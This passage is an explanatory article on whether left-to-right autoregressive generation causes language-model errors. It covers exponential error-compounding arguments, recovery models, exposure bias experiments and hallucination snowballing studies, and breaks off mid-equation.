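# Does left-to-right generation cause language models' errors, and do diffusion language models avoid them?

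## What does it mean for a language model to be autoregressive?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to texts and can generate new ones. Most large language models, including those behind familiar chatbots, are autoregressive, which means they generate text one piece at a time, from left to right, with each piece depending on everything before it. The best-known alternative is the diffusion language model, which starts from a block of masked or random symbols and refines many positions over repeated steps. It can use text on both sides of a gap to predict what belongs there.

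Language models make false statements, contradict themselves and fail to follow instructions. Some researchers attribute these errors to left-to-right generation and expect models that revise a whole passage at once to do better. "Autoregressive" can mean at least four different things, so testing this idea requires specifying which of them is supposed to cause the errors.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

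A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model reads these five tokens and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. With invented numbers, "Canberra" might get 0.80, "Sydney" 0.15, and all other tokens together 0.05. A separate procedure then picks one token. If it always takes the most probable, it picks "Canberra". If it samples, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, it picks "Sydney" about 15 times in 100. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the procedure picks a special token that marks the end.

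The same model can thus produce a true sentence or a false one, depending on which tokens are drawn. Developers rarely choose the most likely token every time. They adjust the probabilities before sampling, for instance by discarding all but the most likely tokens. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) treats these adjustments as a way to control how much a model makes up.

### The chain rule

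Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x) = Πₜ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here x is the text, xₜ is its token number t, and the bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any probability distribution over texts. For example, suppose a model should produce "Paris France" with probability 0.5, "Paris Texas" with 0.2, and "Rome Italy" with 0.3. The first word should then be "Paris" with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and "Rome" with 0.3. After "Paris", the second word should be "France" with probability 0.5/0.7 and "Texas" with 0.2/0.7. After "Rome", it should always be "Italy". A model that writes one word at a time with these probabilities produces each text exactly as often as intended. It produces "Paris France", for instance, with probability 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.5, and the false "Rome France" with probability 0.3 × 0 = 0.

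The same two operations work for any table of probabilities and for texts of any length. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) states that every distribution over sequences has a next-token predictor that reproduces it. The factorisation alone therefore does not rule out any correct output.

The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training a model to predict the next token is the same objective as training it to fit whole documents. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this equivalence to argue that one popular explanation of false output fails statistically. According to that explanation, a model writes a plausible opening that no true ending fits. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add that human speakers also produce one word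 at a time.

Both papers set aside computation, and the equivalence can fail once it is taken into account. The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* that it doesn't determine how hard they are to sample from. Suppose each text consists of a large number followed by its prime factors. A program that can write in any order can pick the primes, multiply them and put the product in front. A left-to-right program with no private memory has to write the number first and then factor it, which is infeasible for large numbers if factoring is hard, as most cryptographers assume. Cao and Vempala (2025) use the same kind of example in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* to show the limit of the equivalence.

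It is unclear how much ordinary text resembles this case. A model that can write the primes in a draft before its answer avoids the obstacle, and when a user supplies the number, no order of writing makes factoring easier. Still, finding "no statistical reason" doesn't rule out other reasons, such as computational difficulty.

### Four meanings of one word

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes the usual recipe for a language model as a left-to-right factorisation, a causal mask inside the network, training by teacher forcing, and sequential generation. People use "autoregressive" to mean all four together, and often to mean any one of them. A critic could blame each part separately for a model's errors, and researchers can change each one without changing the others.

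The factorisation is the order in which the chain rule takes the tokens. The rule holds for every order, even though early words sometimes depend on later ones, as in the factoring example. *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026) writes the rule for a random shuffle of the positions and notes that a standard causal network can generate text in that order. It also notes the known result that masked diffusion, the kind that starts from masked positions, is equivalent to autoregression in a random order. On this reading, such a model is autoregressive but doesn't generate from left to right. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) likewise treats the order of factorisation as the main difference between diffusion and autoregressive models.

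In teacher forcing, a model learns to predict each next token from the true preceding text, never from its own output. For the training sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model receives the true first five tokens, and training raises the probability of "Canberra". When the model is used, it reads its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

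Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that people in this debate confuse training with generation. Those who worry that errors pile up during generation assume that training produced an accurate predictor, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks teacher forcing fails to produce one. There are other ways to train autoregressive models. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) used an objective that compares sequences the model generates with real ones. Reinforcement learning, now a routine stage in building chatbots, also departs from teacher forcing, because the model writes its own answers and the training rewards the good ones.

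People who criticize autoregressive models most often object to decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text. An ordinary decoder never erases a token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls this the main structural vulnerability of autoregressive generation, because the model cannot undo an early error, which may then spread through later reasoning. One remedy, which requires no change to the model, is a separate program that checks the text, cuts off a faulty ending and samples again.

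Another remedy is to train the model to delete its mistakes. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) used teacher forcing to train a standard causal transformer to predict editing actions (insert a token, move the cursor, delete, stop) instead of a plain stream of text. During training, Diab sometimes inserted a wrong token and taught the model to delete it. The resulting models backspaced a just-typed token with probability 0.85 to 0.87 if it was a repeat and 0.01 to 0.04 if it was correct. But they rarely caught wrong tokens that looked plausible, which evidently limits how much the ability to delete helps. Two of three automated judges preferred the text of an ordinary autoregressive model of the same size.

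Diffusion models do not necessarily erase earlier tokens either. According to *NAVIRA* (2026), the standard decoders of Dream and LLaDA, two well-known examples, typically leave tokens from earlier steps fixed. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) describes this inability to revise as a key limitation of mask-based diffusion. To allow revision, designers have to add remasking, which returns a chosen token to the unknown state.

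Causal attention is part of the network's design. Most language models are transformers, in which each position gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. A causal mask restricts each position to itself and the positions before it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists this restriction among the causes of false output. But a model can also generate from left to right without attention. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that one such model, Mamba, failed on the same planning task as the transformer, so the causal mask cannot fully explain the failures on that task.

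Conversely, Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *WeDLM*, ran masked diffusion under a strict causal mask. They moved the known tokens to the front of the input, so that predictions at every masked position could draw on all the known text, and labelled each token with its true position. Their model averaged 77.36 on a set of benchmarks, against 75.12 for Qwen3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model from the same family as the model they started from. Their extra training may account for part of that gap, but the result shows that diffusion can work well without two-way attention.

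A single network can generate text either left to right or by diffusion, in which case "autoregressive" describes a decoding setting that the user chooses. Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, trained one set of weights on both objectives. In one of their experiments, with an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on six coding and mathematics benchmarks averaged 70.6% with left-to-right decoding and 69.8% with diffusion.

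### The unwanted outputs

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model, or one that its sources do not support. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and on three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call a hallucination extrinsic when it conflicts with the training data or the outside world, and intrinsic when it contradicts the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

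*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) also counts logical inconsistency, nonsense and departures from instructions as hallucinations. Keeping these separate is more useful, because a change of method might fix one but not another. Incoherent text contradicts itself or stops following from what came before. In a repetition loop, the model produces the same token or phrase over and over. Cundy and Ermon associate this especially with smaller models and with settings that favour the most probable tokens. Toxic text is abusive or hateful. Broken format means output that violates a required structure, such as code with a missing bracket. A model may also ignore an instruction, for example by writing five sentences when the user asked for two.

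The stage of training matters to all of these. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with examples or rewards, and developers often use it to reduce hallucination. Post-training can remove faults in the base model, but it can also introduce new ones.

Many current models reason before they answer by generating intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) treats these tokens as auxiliary computation and judges only the final answer. The model still cannot delete a wrong step, but this matters less because it can write that the step was wrong, redo it, and give a correct answer.

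### The strong and the weak claim

The strong form of the claim is that left-to-right generation is the root cause of these faults, so only replacing it will remove them. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called autoregressive language models "doomed". He wrote that they "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", that they are not controllable, and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated this view in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In the slides, he supports it with a short calculation in which a small chance of error at each token makes the chance of a correct answer fall exponentially with length. This argument is aimed mainly at one of the four parts of the recipe, decoding that cannot take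 a token back.

The weak form of the claim is that left-to-right generation is one of several causes of errors. Surveys tend to take this view. Cossio lists autoregression as one of ten model-related causes of hallucination, alongside four related to data and three related to prompts. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors mainly to fitting a model to its training text, but they also accept that a particular architecture can add more.

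To support the weak form, it would be enough to show that a diffusion model makes fewer errors than an autoregressive model that shares its size, data or starting weights and differs mainly in how it generates text. The strong form would need evidence that the faults persist in autoregressive models however well people train them, and largely disappear in models that generate text in another way.

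## Does the chance of a correct answer fall exponentially with its length?

Much of the case against left-to-right generation rests on a calculation one line long. Picture every text a model could write as a tree that branches at each token. Some branches lead to correct answers and the rest do not. In the Harvard slides, LeCun writes e for the probability that a token takes the text out of the correct part of the tree. An ordinary decoder cannot erase that token, so the text stays outside. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

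P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. Better training lowers e, but halving e only doubles the length a model can manage at a given reliability. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives the half-life, the length over which the chance of success halves, as roughly ln 2 / e. That is about 70 tokens when e is 1% and 700 when it is 0.1%. To get 1,000-token answers right 90% of the time, a model could produce only one fatal token in about 9,500.

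LeCun calls such models doomed because of this calculation, but he has himself acknowledged a weakness in it, the assumption that errors are independent. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called this "a very strong assumption", though he went on to describe the drift as exponential. In slides for a New York University seminar, LeCun (2025) repeated the formula and added the words "assuming independence of errors".

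Fridman asked whether a model that starts to go wrong might recover because true statements are common in its training text. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, perhaps 80% of them, but that the remaining prompts are far too many to cover. He added that an unusual prompt, even a string of random characters, can make a model produce nonsense. This argument concerns gaps in training and would apply equally to a model that writes in another order, so it doesn't support the formula.

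Miranda accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one.

### A constant error rate

One version of the formula holds without any of these assumptions. Let eₜ be the probability that token t leaves the correct part of the tree, given that all earlier tokens stayed inside it. Then

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

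This product falls at least exponentially if eₜ stays above some fixed positive level however long the text gets, but not if eₜ shrinks quickly enough. For example, if the first token fails 1% of the time, the second 0.5%, the third 0.33%, and so on, a 1,000-token answer is correct 93% of the time.

The rate certainly varies from token to token. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model can easily go wrong at "Canberra" and hardly at all at "of". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, turn this observation into a model with two error rates:

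P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, whose correctness depends on distant context or on knowledge of the world. The other n − k tokens follow from grammar and nearby words, and Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the error rate on these tokens approaches zero as context builds up. Reliability then depends on how k grows with the length of the text, and they distinguish three cases. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the chance of a correct answer falls as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, the chance falls faster, but still more slowly than exponentially. If k stops growing, because even a long argument depends on a limited number of decisions, the chance levels off.

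The table below works these out for key tokens that fail 1% of the time and other tokens that never fail. The first two rows show exponential decay for comparison.

| Number of key tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token (LeCun's formula) | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 9% of tokens | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Square root of n | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| Logarithm of n (base 2) | 94% | 90% | 87% |
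| Fixed at 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The second row matters because Arbuzov and colleagues use the 9% share themselves, taking it from an earlier measurement of how many tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. They call this share "small and stable", but if it is stable, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, only about eleven times slower. Their case for slower growth rests partly on systems that compress a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. Those results concern how much of a text a model needs to read, not how often it errs when writing. Their argument also requires an error rate very close to zero on the ordinary tokens. At 0.01% each, 10,000 of them would by themselves reduce the chance of a correct answer to 37%.

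Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework synthesizes other people's findings. They fitted none of its three regimes to data, and nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The framework explains how the chance of a correct answer could avoid falling exponentially with length, but it doesn't establish whether this happens in real answers.

### Independence

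Errors tend to cluster, because some questions are much harder for a model than others. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more answers correct, since several errors in one answer spoil only that answer. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's tokens are wrong on half of all questions, and 1.9% on the other half. The average is still 1%. For 100-token answers, the chance of a correct answer is 90% on the easy half and 15% on the hard half, or 53% overall, compared with 37% under LeCun's formula. For 1,000-token answers, it is 18% overall, compared with 0.004%.

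But clustering only delays the decline. In this example, the chance of a correct answer to any single question still falls exponentially with length, and by 10,000 tokens even the answers to the easy half of the questions are almost always wrong.

Errors can also cluster within an answer. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that after a mistake on a key token, later tokens tend to be consistent with it, which produces a fluent passage based on a false premise. This resembles snowballing, in which a model makes further false claims because they fit an earlier one. The later errors make the answer worse, but under a strict test of correctness, the first mistake already made it wrong.

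Correlation between errors also affects how much repeated attempts help. If a model answers the same question several times and makes a mistake in a different place each time, a majority vote among the final answers can recover the right one. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Voting helps little when the model lacks the relevant fact, because every attempt is then likely to fail in the same way.

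### Recovery

In LeCun's tree, a text that leaves the correct part can never return to it. Whether a mistake takes the text out of that part depends on what counts as a correct answer. Any wrong token does so if the text has to be flawless as written. But if an answer can include "no, that step was wrong" and still count as correct, many mistakes leave the text in the correct part, and e should include only the mistakes that the model will not repair. This makes e much smaller than the rate at which the model makes mistakes.

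Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and a chance of returning. Let a model on track go wrong with probability e per step, and a model off track return with probability r. If aₜ is the probability of being on track after t steps, then

aₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)aₜ + r(1 − aₜ)

The first term covers staying on track and the second covers coming back. In the long run aₜ settles where the two sides are equal, so that a = (1 − e)a + r(1 − a), which gives

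a = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.11, or 91%. A model that starts on track has a 94% chance of being on track after ten steps. The chance falls to about 91% after fifty steps and stays there however long the text becomes. If r = 0, the equation reduces to LeCun's (1 − e)ᵗ. Otherwise, the long-run level depends on how r compares with e. It is 50% if r equals e, but only 9% if r is a tenth of e.

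Over 100 steps with these numbers, the model has a 37% chance of never making a mistake and a 91% chance of being on track at the end. The second figure is the relevant one when someone asks for the solution to an equation and ignores the working. The first is more relevant for a biography, because a false date stays in the text even if everything after it is true. A program falls somewhere between, because one wrong character can break it, but the programmer can run it and ask for a repair.

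The two-state model also has a weakness, because it treats every mistake as repairable. Suppose one mistake in a hundred is permanent, perhaps because the language model cannot notice it. The chance of being on track at the end is then about 83% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. This is still exponential decay, but about a hundred times slower than if no mistake could be repaired. Recovery therefore makes far longer answers possible, but it removes the limit on length only if every mistake can be repaired. Miranda presents the two-state model as a hypothesis to fit to curves of success by length, and reports no such data.

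### Drift away from human text

A debate on the forum LessWrong concerns whether training can teach a model to recover from its mistakes. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* answers a version of the argument by a commenter called Razied, which is essentially about exposure bias, since a model in use reads its own output. In Razied's example, a model writing chess commentary writes that a queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain such mistakes, so the model has never seen how to continue after one, and it carries on as if the queen were gone. Razied thought that fixing this with examples would take a collection of model mistakes and corrections many times larger than the internet.

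The post replies that a model needs to learn only how to correct small deviations, because they would then never grow into large ones. Human language may also be rich enough to teach a model how people think, including how they correct themselves. The post calls this speculative.

In the comments, the writer Gwern calls LeCun's claim trivially wrong because inner monologue works. When a model reasons in writing and corrects a wrong step, the probability of error rises and then falls, which the formula does not allow. The assumption that errors only accumulate is therefore false, though we can't infer from one successful correction how often models correct themselves.

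Razied responded with a second argument that does not use e. If a model's next-token probabilities differ from those of human writers, its typical texts become less probable as human texts the longer they get. At n tokens, they are less probable than typical human texts by a factor of about exp(−nτ), where τ measures the difference per token. The author answered that unlikely text need not be wrong, and a small example supports this. Suppose human writers choose British spellings seven times in ten and a model three times in ten. Over 20 such words, a typical text by the model is about 880 times less probable as human writing than a typical human text, even though neither spelling is a mistake.

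By the end of the exchange, Razied was less convinced that such models were doomed and suggested that each ability holds up over a different length of text. Grammar might never fail, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text. GPT-4, a model from 2023, played legal chess for about 30 moves and then suggested three illegal ones. Razied expected the most trouble where people do not show their thinking in public, as in scientific papers. Other commenters pointed out that long documents often divide into sections that depend little on one another. They also noted that science and evolution build on earlier steps too, but experiments and natural selection remove errors.

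### Measured curves

In some tasks almost any error makes the answer wrong, and success on them falls faster with length than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on tasks that repeat one simple operation many times. In one, the model replaced every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, so that ADBAA became BACBB. In another, it added two long whole numbers. In the third, it multiplied strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with simple multiplication rules, while keeping track of an overall factor. An answer counted only if all of it was correct. The researchers switched off tools such as calculators and usually posed 100 problems at each length.

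The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, all since overtaken. Their success stayed high for short strings and then collapsed. The length at which it passed 50% ranged from 7 to 344 positions, depending on the model and the task. Hou and colleagues compared the exponential law with four alternatives on 19 curves, and the exponential fitted far worse on every one. The alternatives fitted about equally well, so the data do not settle the exact shape. One of them is

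P(correct) = exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

where N is the number of positions, β₀ is a basic error rate and α sets how fast errors grow with length. If α = 1, this is ordinary exponential decay. With the illustrative values β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02, success is 88% at 50 positions, 49% at 100 and 6% at 150. An exponential curve through the same middle point would give 70%, 49% and 34%.

Hou and colleagues also tried splitting the operator task into parts, asking for each separately and then joining the results. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Under LeCun's formula, splitting should make no difference, because two halves that each succeed with probability (1 − e)ⁿᐟ² succeed together with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less when the overall factor had to be right as well, because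 it often made mistakes when joining correct parts.

Long exact outputs are therefore even less reliable than the simple formula suggests, at least for these models. Clustering alone can't explain this, because clustered errors make success fall more slowly, so the error rate must rise with the length of the job. Hou and colleagues propose that errors at one position affect others, but they leave the mechanism open, and the same curves would appear if longer jobs made every step harder. They did not test a model that writes in another order, so it is unknown whether left-to-right generation contributes to the collapse.

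These results are compatible with the two-rate model. In a string of letters to replace, every letter is a key token and none is easy, so k equals n. Most prose is less strict, since one clumsy word doesn't necessarily ruin an essay. A test of Arbuzov and colleagues' account would have to measure how quickly the number of key tokens grows with length in ordinary writing.

### Long proofs and checkers

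Mathematical proofs are a natural test of the formula because they are long and a single error can invalidate them. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 250,000 pages, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes it as machine-verified. At an assumed 500 tokens a page, that is 125 million tokens. For a single uninterrupted run to have an even chance of producing a text of that length without a fatal error, e would have to be below one in 180 million.

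Claude doesn't need to be that reliable to write a long proof if it can use a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts or rejects formal steps. Suppose a proof consists of pieces of 500 tokens and each token fails 1% of the time. One attempt at a piece succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Without a checker, the chance of getting m pieces right in a row is about 0.007ᵐ, which soon becomes negligible. With a checker, the system can retry each piece until it passes, which takes about 150 attempts on average, so the total work grows in proportion to m.

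The chance that a piece is correct still falls exponentially with the length of the piece. For pieces of 1,000 tokens, the average rises from 150 attempts to about 23,000, so it is better to check small steps. LeCun made a related complaint in the 2024 interview, calling it "incredibly wasteful" to generate many candidates and keep the best. This objection is about efficiency, and it is much weaker than a claim that the errors cannot be fixed.

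The finished proof contains only what passed the check, so we can infer little from its length about how often the model erred. People also contributed a great deal. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, stresses that Alpöge guided the work over months and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. Still, the result counts against the strong claim in mathematics, because a left-to-right generator can help produce very long correct texts when something reliable checks its output. Miranda makes the same distinction between autoregressive models with a verifier and those without one. The argument doesn't carry over easily to a biography or a news summary, since no program can check every statement about the world the way Lean checks a proof.

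### LeCun's case in 2026

The formula does not appear in the slides for LeCun's April 2026 lecture at Brown University. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, grants that predicting the next piece "works great for text and other discrete symbol sequences". He now objects that it fails for video, sensor readings and other continuous data, and that language-model agents choose actions without predicting their effects. The Decoder reported that he made the first of these objections in an earlier debate with the physicist Adam Brown, arguing that a dictionary lists a finite number of words, but no list could cover everything that might happen next in a video.

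He has not changed his conclusion. In the slides, he advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered them a dead end in July. After the Riemann proof, he joked that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*).

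The system LeCun proposes instead also works step by step. It has a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, which the slides describe applying "auto-regressively in representation space". Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors can build up there as well. To address this, LeCun proposes adding higher levels that predict further ahead in less detail. He objects to models that start writing before they have planned an answer. In the 2024 interview, he described using a simple autoregressive decoder to put the finished plan into words, so his system could still write from left to right.

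## Do a model's early mistakes cause later ones?

Suppose a model gets a date wrong in its second sentence and two names wrong in its fifth. The first mistake may have led to the others, or the model may just be weak on the subject. We can't tell which from the finished text, because hard questions also make errors cluster. To separate the two explanations, researchers insert a mistake into the text a model is continuing, then compare what it writes next with what it writes after a correct version.

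### Exposure bias

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that one early mistake could quickly lead to more, because a model trained with teacher forcing never encounters its own mistakes during training.

To remedy this, they mixed true and generated text during training. At each position, the model read either the true previous token or one it had produced itself, chosen at random. The true token was more likely to be chosen early in training, and the model's own token later. The model was always trained to predict the true next token. If a caption read "a dog on a sofa" and the model had produced "cat" instead of "dog", it still had to predict "on" next.

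Inserting a model's own words into its training input helped modestly with recurrent networks, the standard design before transformers. On image captions, a score for similarity to human captions rose from 89.5 to 92.1. But the score also rose to 90.9 when Bengio and colleagues inserted random words instead, so about half of the gain did not depend on practice with the model's own mistakes. A model that always read its own output during training scored only 49.7, because it had trouble learning the task.

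These experiments tested a cure without measuring the disease. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tried to measure it directly. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue two kinds of opening, one taken from real articles and one that the model had written. They then calculated

exposure bias = (quality after a real opening) / (quality after the model's own opening)

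If mistakes accumulate, this ratio should be clearly above 1 and grow with the length of the opening. For openings of 20 to 60 tokens, it stayed at about 1.01 or below on several automatic measures of quality and variety. Human raters also scored the continuations from 0 to 5. For 20-token openings, they gave 3.74 when the opening was real text and 3.72 when the model had written it. For 60-token openings, they gave 3.61 and 3.59.

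Worse openings did more harm to the text that followed. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a real opening, the quality of the model's continuation fell by 6% to 10%. But the loss shrank as the model wrote more, and they suggest that this ability to recover stops errors from building up.

The measures used by He et al. reward fluent text that resembles Wikipedia, whether or not it is true. In one sample, the model continued its own article about the air force officer Frank Headlam by writing that he flew Mitsubishi Zeros, Japanese fighters, in the weeks after the war. He et al. also acknowledge that a model that ignored its context completely would pass their test. We can conclude that fluency did not break down over these short lengths, but detecting factual errors requires a different test.

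### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for false claims that a model makes only because it has already given a wrong answer. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number prime? The numbers lay between 1,000 and 20,000, and the correct answer was always yes.
- Has any US senator represented this state and attended this college? The correct answer was always no.
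- Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one particular city to another? The correct answer was always no.

A model has to invent something specific to defend a wrong answer, such as a factorization, a senator's education or a flight. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said it was not, because 13 × 745 = 9677, but that product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

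Of the two models in the study, ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly on average, and GPT-4 answered 83% wrongly. The researchers then asked each model about its own false claims, each in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. In those cases the model could answer the smaller question correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the false claim.

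Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to answering before reasoning. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT's was 98.40%. Checking whether a number is prime takes a series of steps, and a transformer can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before each token. A model that opens with "No" has therefore answered before completing those steps. The "No" stays in the text, and the natural continuation of "No, 9677 is not a prime number" is a factorization, even though 9677 is prime.

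If this is right, reasoning before answering should help. The researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question, and the share of wrong answers fell sharply:

| Questions | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, step by step | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 7.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 27.8% | 88.4% | 4.2% |

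The improvement came mostly from avoiding the first mistake rather than recovering after it. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers with the new prompt, and 55 of them contained a claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. Sampling more randomly hardly helped, since GPT-4 still got 82% of the questions wrong at the most random setting.

Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a slight preference for the other answer could produce a very high error rate. For the prime-number questions, "No" was both the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to every follow-up, so a model that favoured "No" would seem to recognise its own mistakes. The flight questions avoid this problem because the wrong first answer was "Yes", and both models still recognised at least 94% of their false claims on them.

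The 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not reason before answering unless a user asked them to. Many current models do so by default, so the study's rates don't apply to them.

### Does a mistake make the next step worse?

Multiplication provides a simple test of how earlier text affects the next token. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 592 × 392 ends in 4 because 2 × 2 = 4. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) measured the open model Llama 2-13B's confidence in the correct last digit when multiplying two five-digit numbers. Average confidence was 0.13 when the model wrote the whole answer and 0.43 when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits, even though the last digit doesn't depend on them.

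Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model may detect that its answer has gone wrong and then keep making mistakes. The supplied digits also show how much of the answer remains, which could be a simpler explanation for part of the gain. On 592 × 392, the model's most likely next step after five digits was to end the answer, although the product has six.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a larger test with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They told the models to answer directly, without reasoning first.

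All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. Accuracy on single turns also fell. This decline was not just one early mistake carried forward, because the researchers judged each turn only by whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total. If the total was wrongly 40 and the next word was worth 7, then 47 counted as correct.

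To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that length alone does some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect under the same condition. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even in these very large models.

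Sinha and colleagues think this happens because a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains good examples to imitate. If this explanation is right, the problem doesn't depend on left-to-right order, because a model that filled gaps in any order could also learn to match the errors around each gap.

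Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models. When they reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, so it was not finding the mistakes. The system also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this separation from earlier turns kept accuracy stable, or that reinforcement learning had made the models less likely to continue a pattern.

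Models that did not reason also did better when the researchers removed older turns from the conversation. That works for a running total, where the latest turns contain what the model needs, but not for a task that depends on details in the removed turns. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well. Some Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

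The effect may matter outside such exercises. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts by AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that the agents had similarly repeated earlier mistakes in 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step of a real task was wrong.

### When errors grow and when they fade

He and colleagues found that errors faded, while Sinha and colleagues found that they led to more. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, give a mathematical account in which both can happen. It depends on how sensitive each step is to errors in the steps before it. In the simplest case, where each step depends only on the last one,

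eₜ₊₁ = s eₜ + ε

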